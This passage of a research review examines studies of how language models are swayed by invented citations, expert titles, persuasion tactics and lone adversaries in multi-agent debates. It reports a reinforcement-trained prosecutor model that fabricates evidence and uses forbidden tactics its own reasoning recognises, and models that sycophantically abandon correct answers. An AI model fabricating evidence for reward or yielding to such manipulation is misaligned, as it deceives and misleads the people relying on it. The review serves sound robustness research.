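A more serious concern is that the scoring may count caution as error. Suppose a model is given a true statement with an invented reference and replies that it cannot find the article and so cannot confirm the statement. This reply does not deny the statement, but the judge has only two labels and may mark it as a hallucination. Khurana and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

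The general-knowledge results make this kind of scoring error hard to dismiss. On true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations, error rates reached 77.9% for Llama and 77.4% for Claude. These claims are short statements based on Wikipedia, and it would be surprising if Claude flatly denied three-quarters of them. Doubts about the citations could account for many of these errors.

Two researchers checked a sample of 1,500 responses. The paper reports that they agreed on 90.7%, but it does not make clear how often the judge agreed with them. Even with perfect agreement, a single label would not distinguish doubt about the claim from doubt about the citation. Scoring the two separately would solve this problem.

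Another flaw in the general-knowledge set is that its "real" citations refer to publications that exist but do not support the claims. Wikipedia statements do not come with academic citations, so the researchers took the details from the science, law and medicine sets. This makes the comparison between real and fabricated citations nearly meaningless for the general-knowledge set. The flaw does not explain the 77% figures, because those come from the fabricated condition.

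### An expert's word with nothing behind it

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. The endorsement was a single line, with no document, saying that a certain kind of person thought the answer was, say, B. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Each question appeared nine times, once without an endorsement and twice for each of the four people, who endorsed the right answer one time and a wrong answer the other.

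An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical dataset on its own. A wrong answer attributed to a physician lowered its accuracy by 35.6 points, while the same answer attributed to a first-year student lowered it by 1.9. The physician's wrong answer also made the model more confident. Only the job title changed, so the difference is due to authority rather than evidence or argument.

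Even when a first-year student's answer was correct, it lowered the model's accuracy by 12.7 points and that of two Gemma models by 8 to 9 points. A weak source seems to have counted against a true answer, much as a dubious citation did in AuthorityBench.

Qwen-2.5-14B does not fit this account. It gained 18.1 points on the same questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, and 6.2 when the student endorsed the right one. If the model were simply discounting beginners, a correct endorsement should have lowered its score. Any extra line probably changed how it chose among the answer letters, and such instability makes the smaller differences in the study harder to interpret.

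Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are no less susceptible, but their method cannot really show this. Reasoning models normally work through a problem in writing before answering, and the researchers measured the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write anything. Without an endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on the medical questions, about what guessing among four options would give.

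To test the mechanism, the researchers wrote correct answers in the style of an expert and of a beginner, without job titles, and recorded the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two styles. Subtracting this difference while the model answered made a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer less harmful. An expert's title and an expert's prose thus seem to have partly the same effect inside a model, which makes it harder to separate the effect of authority from that of wording.

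### Arguments on questions with no agreed answer

*MillStone* tested nine models on 107 disputed issues, such as whether schools should require uniforms. Most positions on these issues are matters of opinion, unlike exam questions, which have a right answer that a model could in principle work out. The 517 arguments for and 498 against came from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, and were written by people and supported by citations. The models chose a side after reading no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mixture or an even one. Four of the models answered only the ten issues on which the other five disagreed most.

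Many of the models' positions changed substantially after they read arguments. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues. It supported removal in every trial after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it in 97.2% of trials after reading only arguments against. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials, but it stopped declining on such issues once it read any arguments, even balanced ones.

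One dissenting document could undo the effect of several others. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of trials. A single argument shifted eight of the nine models by more than 50% on at least one issue each. This helps both attackers who can place only one page among honest ones and defenders who can get one honest page into a slanted collection. A lone argument may be so effective partly because it lets a model return to a view it already favoured.

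The benchmark's main score runs from 0 to 100 and gives most weight to changes of side under mixed or balanced arguments, so a score of 7 does not mean that a model is hard to persuade. A model that completely reversed itself whenever it read only opposing arguments, and never otherwise, would score about 11. Claude Opus 4 scored 7.14 across all issues, the highest of the five models tested on them, and Grok 3 led on the ten contested issues with 10.58.

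*MillStone* concludes that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. The experiment shows that arguments can, but it does not separate the effect of a source's authority from the effects of an argument's reasons, evidence and wording. It did not compare the same argument with and without its citations, or from a respected and an obscure source.

### Moving a probability by the right amount

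A change in a model's answer doesn't show how strong the evidence was. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether a model's confidence changes as Bayes' theorem requires. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence and recorded the models' answers and stated confidence.

GPT-4o behaved roughly as it should on school science questions. Without evidence, its confidence was 92.5% and its accuracy was 73%. A supporting passage raised these figures to 98.6% and 91.5%, while a conflicting passage lowered them to 87.5% and 67.5%. GPT-3.5 did much worse on mathematical word problems. A conflicting explanation raised its confidence from 74% to 93.1%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

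An irrelevant passage taken from another science question cut GPT-4o's confidence to 86.1%, though it should have had no effect. Passages from a completely different field did less harm than passages from the same field, which again suggests that text is more distracting the closer it is to the subject.

Kim and colleagues then compared stronger with weaker evidence for the same correct answer. The stronger passage came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, gave more detail, reported newer findings, or described a controlled experiment instead of a witness's observation. The models stated significantly higher confidence with the stronger passages, but their accuracy was lower with reputable sources and added detail than with the weaker versions. A second measure of confidence, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, did not reliably rise with stronger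 evidence.

These tests can show whether confidence moves in the right direction but not whether it moves too far, because nobody knows how much a passage by an invented expert should count. Igoe and colleagues avoided this problem by using real experiments with known outcomes. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true. One might be that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

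For a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model's probabilities had a significantly better Brier score than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect.

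Igoe and colleagues measured overreaction by comparing each shift in a model's log-odds, its weight of evidence, with the change in how often hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarised the relation as a slope, which is 1 if the shifts are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Alibaba's Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. At that slope, if one result moved the model's probability from 0.50 to 0.91, a log-odds shift of 10 decibans, only 1.3 decibans would be justified on average, which would have taken it to 0.57.

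Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less. Extra training that rewarded accurate probabilities brought one version of Qwen3 to 0.89, so the fault is correctable, at least on this kind of data.

Qwen3 also combined evidence inconsistently. When the untrained model read a supporting and an opposing result together, the combined weight it gave them differed from the sum of their separate weights by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly six in the odds. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave broad summaries more weight than specific measurements that were more relevant to the hypothesis. All these results were genuine, and the models had no reason to suspect that anyone had chosen them for effect, but a model that overreacts to genuine results will presumably overreact to forged ones too.

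### Why the tests disagree about authority

A physician's title shifted models' answers by tens of points, and models favored government agencies over social media users, but a journal's prestige had almost no effect. These results come from different tasks. Schuster and colleagues made both tables equally plausible and ruled out parametric knowledge, so only the source distinguished them, and even a slight preference could decide the answer. In the exam questions, the endorsement was the only outside clue.

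AuthorityBench tested one claim at a time, and the models could often judge correctly whether it was true. They could also treat the citation itself as suspicious. An invented article is no easier to recognise in a famous journal than in an obscure one, so the journal's prestige may have added little.

This kind of suspicion is harder to detect when a model must choose between two documents, because a model that distrusts an added reference can only shift towards the other document. Wan and colleagues would have recorded that shift as a lower win rate, which some of their edits did produce. Their result and the AuthorityBench result may therefore have the same cause, although neither experiment tested for it.

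To update a probability correctly, a model must get both the direction and the size of the change right. Picking the better of two documents depends only on the direction, so a model whose changes are eight times too large can still pick correctly every time. The size matters when a purchasing agent has to decide whether the chance of a leak at 200 °C is low enough to place an order.

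## Which kinds of appeal change a model's answer

Unlike a web page, which is the same for every reader, a seller's agent talking to a purchasing agent can tailor its appeal to that agent and try another if the first fails. Researchers have studied this one-to-one persuasion in two ways. Some assign the persuader an appeal, such as flattery or an expert's endorsement, and count how often the target gives the wrong answer. Others reward the persuader for changing the target's answer and see which appeals it learns to use.

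### Memorable wording beat expert sources

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, compared eleven persuasion tactics from psychology. They took facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false alternative. For example, it pairs the fact that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Munich with the false claim that he worked in Paris. A model used one tactic to write a long paragraph supporting the false version. The same model, acting as the listener, then read the paragraph and answered a question about the fact. The attack succeeded if the model gave the false alternative.

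The table shows success rates over 1,919 facts for seven of the tactics and for a persuader with no assigned tactic. The GPT-4o column averages the model's results on four kinds of fact, weighted by the number of facts of each kind.

| Tactic | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Clear, rhythmic, memorable wording | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |
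| Repeating the main point | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Presenting the information as rare or exclusive | 42% | 46% | 69% | 23% |
| Posing as an expert with credible-sounding sources | 33% | 42% | 61% | 20% |
| Careful reasoning supported by evidence | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Many shallow arguments | 24% | 48% | 70% | 17% |
| Flattery | 21% | 34% | 66% | 7% |

Of these tactics, the expert persuader comes closest to using fabricated evidence, because the model had to support a falsehood by citing studies and institutions. Memorable wording beat the expert by 8 to 15 percentage points in every model. With Qwen and Falcon, the expert did worse than a persuader with no assigned tactic.

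This is evidence for rhetoric, but the messages differed in more than their use of sources. In one published example, GPT-4o had to argue that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai as its language. Writing as an expert, it called the discussion about adopting Thai intriguing and mentioned scholars at Cambridge and Oxford, but the published extract never plainly states that the society had adopted Thai. The version with many arguments called the change a landmark decision, and it persuaded the listener. The expert version may have failed because it was vague, rather than because the listener discounted its sources.

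Tactics that rely on repetition also show the listener the false answer more often, which makes it easier to copy. In a related test without assigned tactics, persuasion succeeded less often when the researchers reworded the question, which suggests that some listeners had picked up a phrase rather than changed their answer to the underlying question. All the instructions asked for a long paragraph, but Ju and colleagues do not report whether the paragraphs were equally long.

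### Statistics, supervisors and good manners

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* varied the presentation of an appeal separately from its type. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and whether a social media post was hateful. Each model then received up to four messages arguing for the opposite answer. After each message, a separate question checked which answer the model now favoured.

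The four appeals followed those in *The Earth is Flat because* (2024), an earlier study of persuasive conversation. One repeated the false claim, and the other three used logic, credibility or emotion. GPT-4o wrote those three and could invent facts for them. For the claim that identical twins can be of different sexes, the logical appeal cited documented medical cases, and the credibility appeal cited a genetics institute. Doctors have reported a few such twins, so the answer that the benchmark treats as wrong is not entirely wrong. The repetition appeal was a single sentence, while the others were whole passages.

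The researchers then attributed these appeals to a supervisor, had GPT-4o reword them politely, or had it add statistics. Their robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one, so a lower score means persuasion worked more often. The scores below are averages over the three subjects and the four appeals.

| Model | Original appeals | From a supervisor | Politer wording | Added statistics |
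|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3 | 44.5 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.5 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 41.4 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

Both the versions with added statistics and the polite versions persuaded four of the six models less often than the original messages did, so GPT-4o's rewriting may itself have weakened the messages. Comparing the two rewritten versions with each other is fairer. On the medical questions, the version with statistics changed more answers than the polite one in all six models, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. On the general knowledge questions, neither version was consistently more persuasive.

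This is some evidence that invented numbers help in a field where readers expect numbers, but the effect is small. The comparison measures only the effect of adding numbers, since the original appeals already contained made-up facts. A human check found that some of the statistics contradicted each other, so a more careful forger might do better.

Using the supervisor's name made the attack more effective against four models but much less effective against Mistral. The largest drop for GPT-4o-mini, from 71.7 to 52.5, came from changing its instructions to say that it had low self-esteem. An outside adversary normally cannot edit those instructions.

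Persistence made relatively little difference. In runs where the models also stated their confidence, 62% of the changes in answer came immediately after the first message, and 91% had occurred by the second.

### Rebuttals with an invented citation

*SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), comes closer to comparing the same challenge with and without a source. It studies *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to move towards a user's stated view whether or not that view is right. *FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy benchmark, describes *SycEval*'s procedure. A model answers a mathematical or medical question, and a challenger disputes the answer. At the lowest level, the challenger only contradicts the model. Each higher level adds one element, first a claim of expertise, then a justification, and finally a fabricated citation.

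Fanous and colleagues found that rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong answers, while plain contradiction caused the most changes from wrong to right. This may be because a plain contradiction prompts the model to recheck its answer, whereas a cited rebuttal gives it a specific wrong answer and a reason to adopt it.

However, the levels are cumulative, so the rebuttal with a citation is also the longest and contains every other appeal. The citation may also bring an extra argument. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses similar levels, pairs it with an invented abstract that argues for the challenger's answer. The abstract's reasoning, rather than the supposed publication, might change a model's answer. To isolate the citation's effect, researchers would need to compare this rebuttal with one that has the same reasoning and length but no source.

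*SycEval*'s overall rate of 58.19%, which *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* quotes, counts changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong, and most of them were corrections. It is easily misread as the rate at which models accept falsehoods. *FIGS* points out that the score also does not distinguish a model that accepts a valid challenge from one that gives in to pressure.

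*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports the effects of misleading and correct messages separately, averaged over seven kinds of appeal. GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of a set of difficult exam questions correctly. Three misleading messages lowered its accuracy to 27.3%, while three messages supporting the right answer raised it from the same starting point to 93.5%. GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers and corrected 85% of its wrong ones, so it yielded to misleading messages far too often, though less readily than to correct ones. The paper describes the 27.3% as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct stance, but that share is 49%, and 27.3% is its accuracy across all the questions.

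*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that casual feedback challenging a model's answer swayed the model more readily than feedback written as an evaluation, even when the casual feedback gave little or no justification.

### A confident falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied rhetoric without asking the models to cite sources. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer in a neutral tone, while another defended a wrong answer forcefully and emotionally. A third copy read both in random order, picked one and rated its confidence. On whether sharks get cancer, for example, the copy defending the wrong answer insisted that they do not, because their immune system is unique, and it cited no source.

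Both sides had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. This controls length better than the other comparisons do, although the two sides could still write different amounts within the limit.

Agarwal and Khanna's main measure is the *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* (CW-POR), which counts a mistake more heavily if the judge was sure of it:

CW-POR = total confidence on questions the judge got wrong / total confidence on all questions

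Suppose a judge answers four questions with confidence 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and gets only the first one wrong. Its ordinary error rate is 25%, but its CW-POR is 0.9 / 2.0, or 45%. Agarwal and Khanna calculated confidence by multiplying the judge's own rating by a second figure based on the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

All five models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most did best when answers were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers lacked the detail needed to tell true from false, and that longer ones left more room for emotional language.

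An adversary can therefore persuade the judge without citing anything. But the experiment does not show that the forceful tone caused the judge's mistakes, because that tone was used for every false answer and no true one. The judge may also have already believed some of the misconceptions. Having both sides write neutrally, and then both forcefully, would separate the effect of tone from the effect of an answer being true.

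### A new conversation after every failure

In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, Cai (2026) gave a persuader up to eight attempts to persuade a target model on each of 50 facts from CounterFact. The target had no memory of earlier conversations. DeepSeek-Chat was the persuader, the target and the judge.

A persuader that chose tactics at random and kept no record of its failures eventually got the model to give the false answer on 48 of the 50 facts. The most elaborate persuader, which analyzed each refusal and then revised its message or changed tactics, succeeded on 45. This difference could easily be due to chance.

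The 96% success rate is less alarming for a single conversation, because a 33% chance of success per attempt would give a 96% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, if each attempt were independent and had the same chance. But a seller's agent that can keep opening new conversations does not need to succeed on the first try.

Cai also asked whether the target accepted the falsehood or merely went along with the request, for example by answering within a hypothetical scenario. The judge labelled 84.7% of the random persuader's successes as genuine persuasion, compared with 78.6% of the elaborate persuader's. These labels look unreliable. In one case, the persuader argued that a formal classification would place Christian worship under Islam, and the target answered "Islam". The judge labelled this persuasion, although it explained that the target had answered within the framing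 supplied, which Cai's rules would class as compliance.

Cai argues that earlier refusals normally help a model keep refusing. This is plausible because Jeripity Venkata found that models switched less often after giving their own answer in an earlier turn. But Cai did not test a target that had access to its earlier refusals. Cai's messages also mixed 20 tactics with fabricated talking points, so the success rate does not separate the effect of evidence from that of rhetoric.

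### A prosecutor rewarded for results

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tactics. Ju and colleagues also tried to train persuaders to choose tactics well, using pairs of successful and failed messages. The training made little difference when the researchers assigned no tactic. Llama's success rate rose from 29% to 30%, Qwen's fell from 44% to 41%, and Falcon's rose from 68% to 70%.

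In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the ones that scored well. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) showed that this training can make even a model with 3 billion parameters more persuasive.

Wei and colleagues used it in the Old Bailey courtroom game described earlier. The prosecutor, a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, has instructions to win a conviction from its fixed list of evidence and to be honest about what it presents. The juror answers each argument with a probability of guilt, and the prosecutor reads the reply and argues again, for three rounds in all. The reward is then:

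reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only measures whether the prosecutor laid out its response correctly. The formula neither rewards honesty nor penalises fabrication. The researchers trained on 1,121 trials for 100 steps and kept another 100 trials for testing.

In the game described earlier, training increased the 4B prosecutor's effect on a stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 and multiplied the number of claims it invented. The 8B prosecutor's effect rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The juror started from a belief of 0.1, so the largest possible increase was 0.90, and both models came close to it.

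In one trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B prosecutor presented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because the Old Bailey records used in the game end in 1913.

The juror could not check any of this because it saw the case summary and the prosecutor's arguments but not the evidence list. Its instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that any evidence it revealed was always true. Milgrom's salesman has to follow the same rule, but this prosecutor could break it. A juror that followed its instructions had to treat the note as real. The large increase in belief therefore shows how effective fabrication can be when the target trusts the evidence and cannot check it. It is much weaker evidence of how a suspicious agent with a search tool would respond.

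The stubborn juror also had instructions to discount rhetoric and demand specific, well-supported proof. A prosecutor with a weak case can supply such proof only by inventing it. This may be why the trained 4B prosecutor fabricated evidence in almost every game against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games against a neutral one. The neutral juror also started from a higher belief of 0.5, so the difference may not come from the instructions alone. Still, a purchasing agent that ignores sales talk and asks for test reports could push a seller to forge them, unless the agent can check the reports.

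After training on trials, both prosecutor models also invented substantially more when playing a seller describing a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The number of inventions by the 8B model more than doubled.

Another model counted a claim as invented only if it introduced a specific, checkable fact, such as a witness, an object or a date, that was in neither the evidence nor the case summary. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on 11 illegitimate tactics in a sample of 30 games. They saw those verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

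### Did the prosecutor know it was inventing evidence?

Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from before, halfway through and after training, then showed them to the prosecutor with the evidence list and asked whether each was true. They asked the question both on its own and by interrupting the trial just before the point where the claim had originally appeared, when the model was still in its role as prosecutor.

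The models recognised fabrications from late in training more easily than early ones, presumably because the late ones were more blatant. But when tested on the same fabrications, models that had trained for longer caught fewer of them. They also did worse when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own. Wei and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor sometimes deceives the juror knowingly and sometimes mistakes its own fabrication for part of the record.

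Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become readier to answer "true" would have produced the same pattern, even if it could tell real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. Adding genuine items from the list would have shown whether this had happened. The example claim, that nobody reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, is also a strange choice, because the researchers' counting rules exclude claims about what is missing from the record.

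### Making the prosecutor more honest

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies aimed at the persuader by counting the different illegitimate tactics it used per game. These tactics include false information, misrepresentation, and coercive moves such as telling the juror what probability to report. The percentages below are for the 4B and 8B prosecutors, in that order.

| Remedy | Illegitimate tactics | Further result |
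|---|---|---|
| Instructions listing allowed and forbidden tactics | Down 6.2% and 13.8% before training | Effect faded during training |
| Those instructions plus honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini | Down 45.1% and 16.4% before training | Effect faded, but not completely |
| Those instructions plus a penalty for each illegitimate tactic | Down 56.7% and 55.3% after training | Juror's belief shift grew by 27.3% and 26.0% |
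| Instructions, honest examples and penalty together | Down 72.1% and 60.5% after training | Juror's belief shift grew by 31.0% and 48.5% |
| Extra training in spotting fabrications | Almost the same as after ordinary training | Detection became nearly perfect |

Instructions did not stop the prosecutor model from using forbidden tactics when the reward favoured them. In some games, its written reasoning correctly identified the forbidden tactics, but it used them in its argument anyway. After being taught to recognise fabrications, the model became very good at identifying false claims but kept making them because it was still rewarded for persuasion.

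The penalty worked better because it changed the reward, although it removed more of the coercive tactics than the distortions. It also made the prosecutor less persuasive. Ordinary training increased the juror's belief shift by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, well above the gains with a penalty. Illegitimate tactics may explain much of the difference, but the penalty may also have discouraged the prosecutor from exploring legitimate ones. These remedies also depend on the developer wanting an honest persuader, and an adversary training its own model would have no reason to use them.

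### Did the fabrications cause the change?

Fabrication and persuasion rose together during training, but this does not show that the first caused the second. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games and measured, for each of 42 tactics, whether the juror's final belief was higher in games where the tactic appeared. They adjusted for the prosecutor model, its instructions, and the case, since some cases have stronger evidence.

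False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics with the strongest positive correlations. Some legitimate tactics, such as anchoring (setting an early reference point), also correlated positively.

These adjustments do not separate the effects of tactics that occur together. A prosecutor that invents a witness may also write a more detailed argument, connect its points more clearly and demand a firmer verdict. If jurors responded only to that demand, fabrication would still correlate with success because the two tactics appeared in the same arguments.

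The analysis also records only whether a tactic appeared at some point in the game, not whether it came before the change in the juror's belief. The prosecutor sees that belief after each round, so it may choose a tactic in response to a belief that has already risen.

The researchers assigned some prosecutors a single tactic, which could have supported a fairer comparison. But they based the correlations on the tactics that a model detected in the arguments, regardless of the instructions. A prosecutor told to use only logic could still count as a fabricator if it invented something.

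The same difficulty applies to *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, by Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026). Their persuader's success rate against the model it was trained against rose from about 24% to over 93%, and it increasingly used fabricated citations. Its success rate against GPT-4o-mini stayed between 25% and 38%, so much of what it learned seems specific to the first model. The citations may have been one of these model-specific tactics, or they may have become more common alongside some other habit that did the persuading.

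Researchers could test this directly by taking a finished argument that contains an invented laboratory report, replacing the report with neutral text of the same length, and showing each version to a fresh copy of the juror. A third version would keep the report's finding but remove the laboratory's name, to separate the effect of the claimed fact from that of its source. Researchers could then repeat the test with a juror that can check the argument against the evidence list, to measure how much of the effect remains.

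## One adversary in a group of debating agents

Amayuelas and colleagues ran a rough version of this test on groups of models in 2024. One member of each group argued for a wrong answer, first without help and then with text from web pages about the question. In most later experiments, the adversary had no documents. Researchers instead studied other factors that let one agent sway a group, such as its stubbornness, its position in the network and how many allies it has.

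### Three agents and a vote

Three copies of a model debate a multiple-choice question for three rounds, starting with separate answers. The group's answer is the majority answer in the last round. One copy, the adversary, starts with a wrong answer and instructions to persuade the others of it. It gets a reminder of that answer in every round so that the others don't win it over.

In one published debate, three agents were asked why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents, running GPT-3.5, first answered correctly that some standard functions do not check the length of a piece of text. The adversary blamed a missing check in external memory. One honest agent switched to the adversary's answer because it found it more general, which gave that answer two of the three votes.

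When three agents decide by majority vote, an adversary among them needs to persuade only one other agent, and it lowers accuracy even if it persuades no one. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Three honest agents will then produce a correct majority on 89.6% of questions. If an adversary replaces one of them, the other two must both be right, which happens only 64% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss from replacing an honest agent is probably smaller.

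The paper's best-known result, that one adversary lowers a group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%, appears to compare groups with and without an adversary, so it includes this lost vote. Two other measures come closer to persuasion because they follow the same group over time:

change in accuracy = group accuracy in the last round − group accuracy in the first round

change in agreement = agreement with the adversary in the last round − agreement in the first round

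Agreement is the share of the honest agents that give the adversary's answer, averaged over all questions. A successful adversary should lower accuracy and raise agreement. Neither measure accounts for the agents' confidence, unlike the CW-POR measure that Agarwal and Khanna used.

The table gives both changes in percentage points, accuracy first. The four question sets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU), medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) and US Supreme Court cases (SCALR).

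| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | SCALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |

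The attack worked on four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4o, whose agents moved away from the adversary's answer on all four sets and became more accurate as a group during the debate on two of them. GPT-4o also played the adversary, so either it was hard to persuade or it argued badly for wrong answers.

Longer debates did not help on TruthfulQA. In debates of up to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, with up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round.

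### What the web pages added

Amayuelas and colleagues imitated retrieval by giving the adversary text from web pages linked to the TruthfulQA questions. The adversary did not run any searches itself. A separate condition used a method called *best-of-N* instead of the web text. The adversary wrote several arguments each time, and another model picked the most convincing one.

| Adversary's method | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o agreement | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 agreement |
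|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.6 | −10.4 | −25.6 | +40.1 |
| With web text | +0.5 | +2.5 | −23.3 | +39.0 |
| Best of several arguments | −5.0 | −9.2 | −32.4 | +30.0 |

With the web text, the GPT-4o agents moved slightly towards the adversary during the debate. Without the text, they had moved away from it. The change in their agreement with the adversary over the debate went from −0.104 to +0.025, a difference equal to about 26 of the 200 answers that two honest agents give to 100 questions. Group accuracy rose by only 0.5 percentage points during the debate, compared with 2.6 without the text. With GPT-3.5, the web text did not help the adversary on either measure.

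Agreement can rise without lowering accuracy if the group was already getting the question wrong. For example, if one honest agent sided with the adversary in the first round, converting the other raises agreement but doesn't change the outcome of the vote. The web text may have worked mainly on questions like that.

Choosing the best of several arguments made the change in the group's accuracy 7.6 points worse with GPT-4o and 6.8 points worse with GPT-3.5. But agreement hardly moved with GPT-4o and rose less than before with GPT-3.5, which is odd if the arguments were more convincing. Some honest agents may have switched to other wrong answers, or the differences may be noise.

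These results are weak evidence that retrieval strengthens an adversary. Of the four comparisons between the original adversary and the one with web text, only the one for GPT-4o's agreement shows a sizeable effect. The test used 100 questions and was repeated five times. Repetition averages out randomness in the models' answers, but it does not correct for an unusual set of questions, and a two-point change in accuracy is only two questions. Both models are old.

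The test may also have put the adversary at a disadvantage, because web pages about a common misconception are likely to correct it. The adversary therefore often had to argue against its own material. An adversary that could search for favourable pages, or write them, would have an easier task. However, no condition gave the adversary irrelevant text of the same length, so even the GPT-4o effect could come from longer or more detailed arguments.

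### Does a later paper confirm it?

According to the abstract of *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026), retrieval can make flawed arguments seem more credible and so strengthen the attack, even when the quality of the retrieval is low. If that is right, an adversary needs only something that looks like research, not good documents. The abstract gives no figure for this claim. The most useful test would compare the same adversary with no documents, with poor ones and with good ones. If the poor documents worked as well as the good ones, the agents would be persuaded by the documents' appearance.

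The other results closely resemble those from 2024. One adversary lowers accuracy by 10–40% and raises agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. The two ways to strengthen the adversary's argument are again retrieval and best-of-N. Adding agents, adding rounds and giving simple warnings again do not reliably stop the attack.

The resemblance does not show that anything is wrong, because an exact replication would also produce it. But the two papers count as separate evidence only if they are independent, and the abstract does not establish that they used different models, questions or runs. Until that is clear, it is safer to treat them as one result about adversaries in debate, plus an unquantified claim about retrieval.

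### How a stubborn agent moves the others

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain the spread of a wrong answer with a model of human opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, an agent's belief in each round is a mixture of what it thought originally, what it thinks now and what its neighbours think:

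new belief = γ × original belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs]

Gamma (γ) is the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its original belief. Alpha (α) is its resistance to changing its current belief. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weights describe how much the agent attends to each neighbour and add up to 1.

Take three agents deciding whether the K-20 valve is rated for 200 °C. The adversary always reports a probability of 1. Two honest agents start at 0.10, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and pay equal attention to the adversary and to each other. (These numbers are invented.) After one exchange, each honest agent's belief is

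0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × [0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10)] = 0.28

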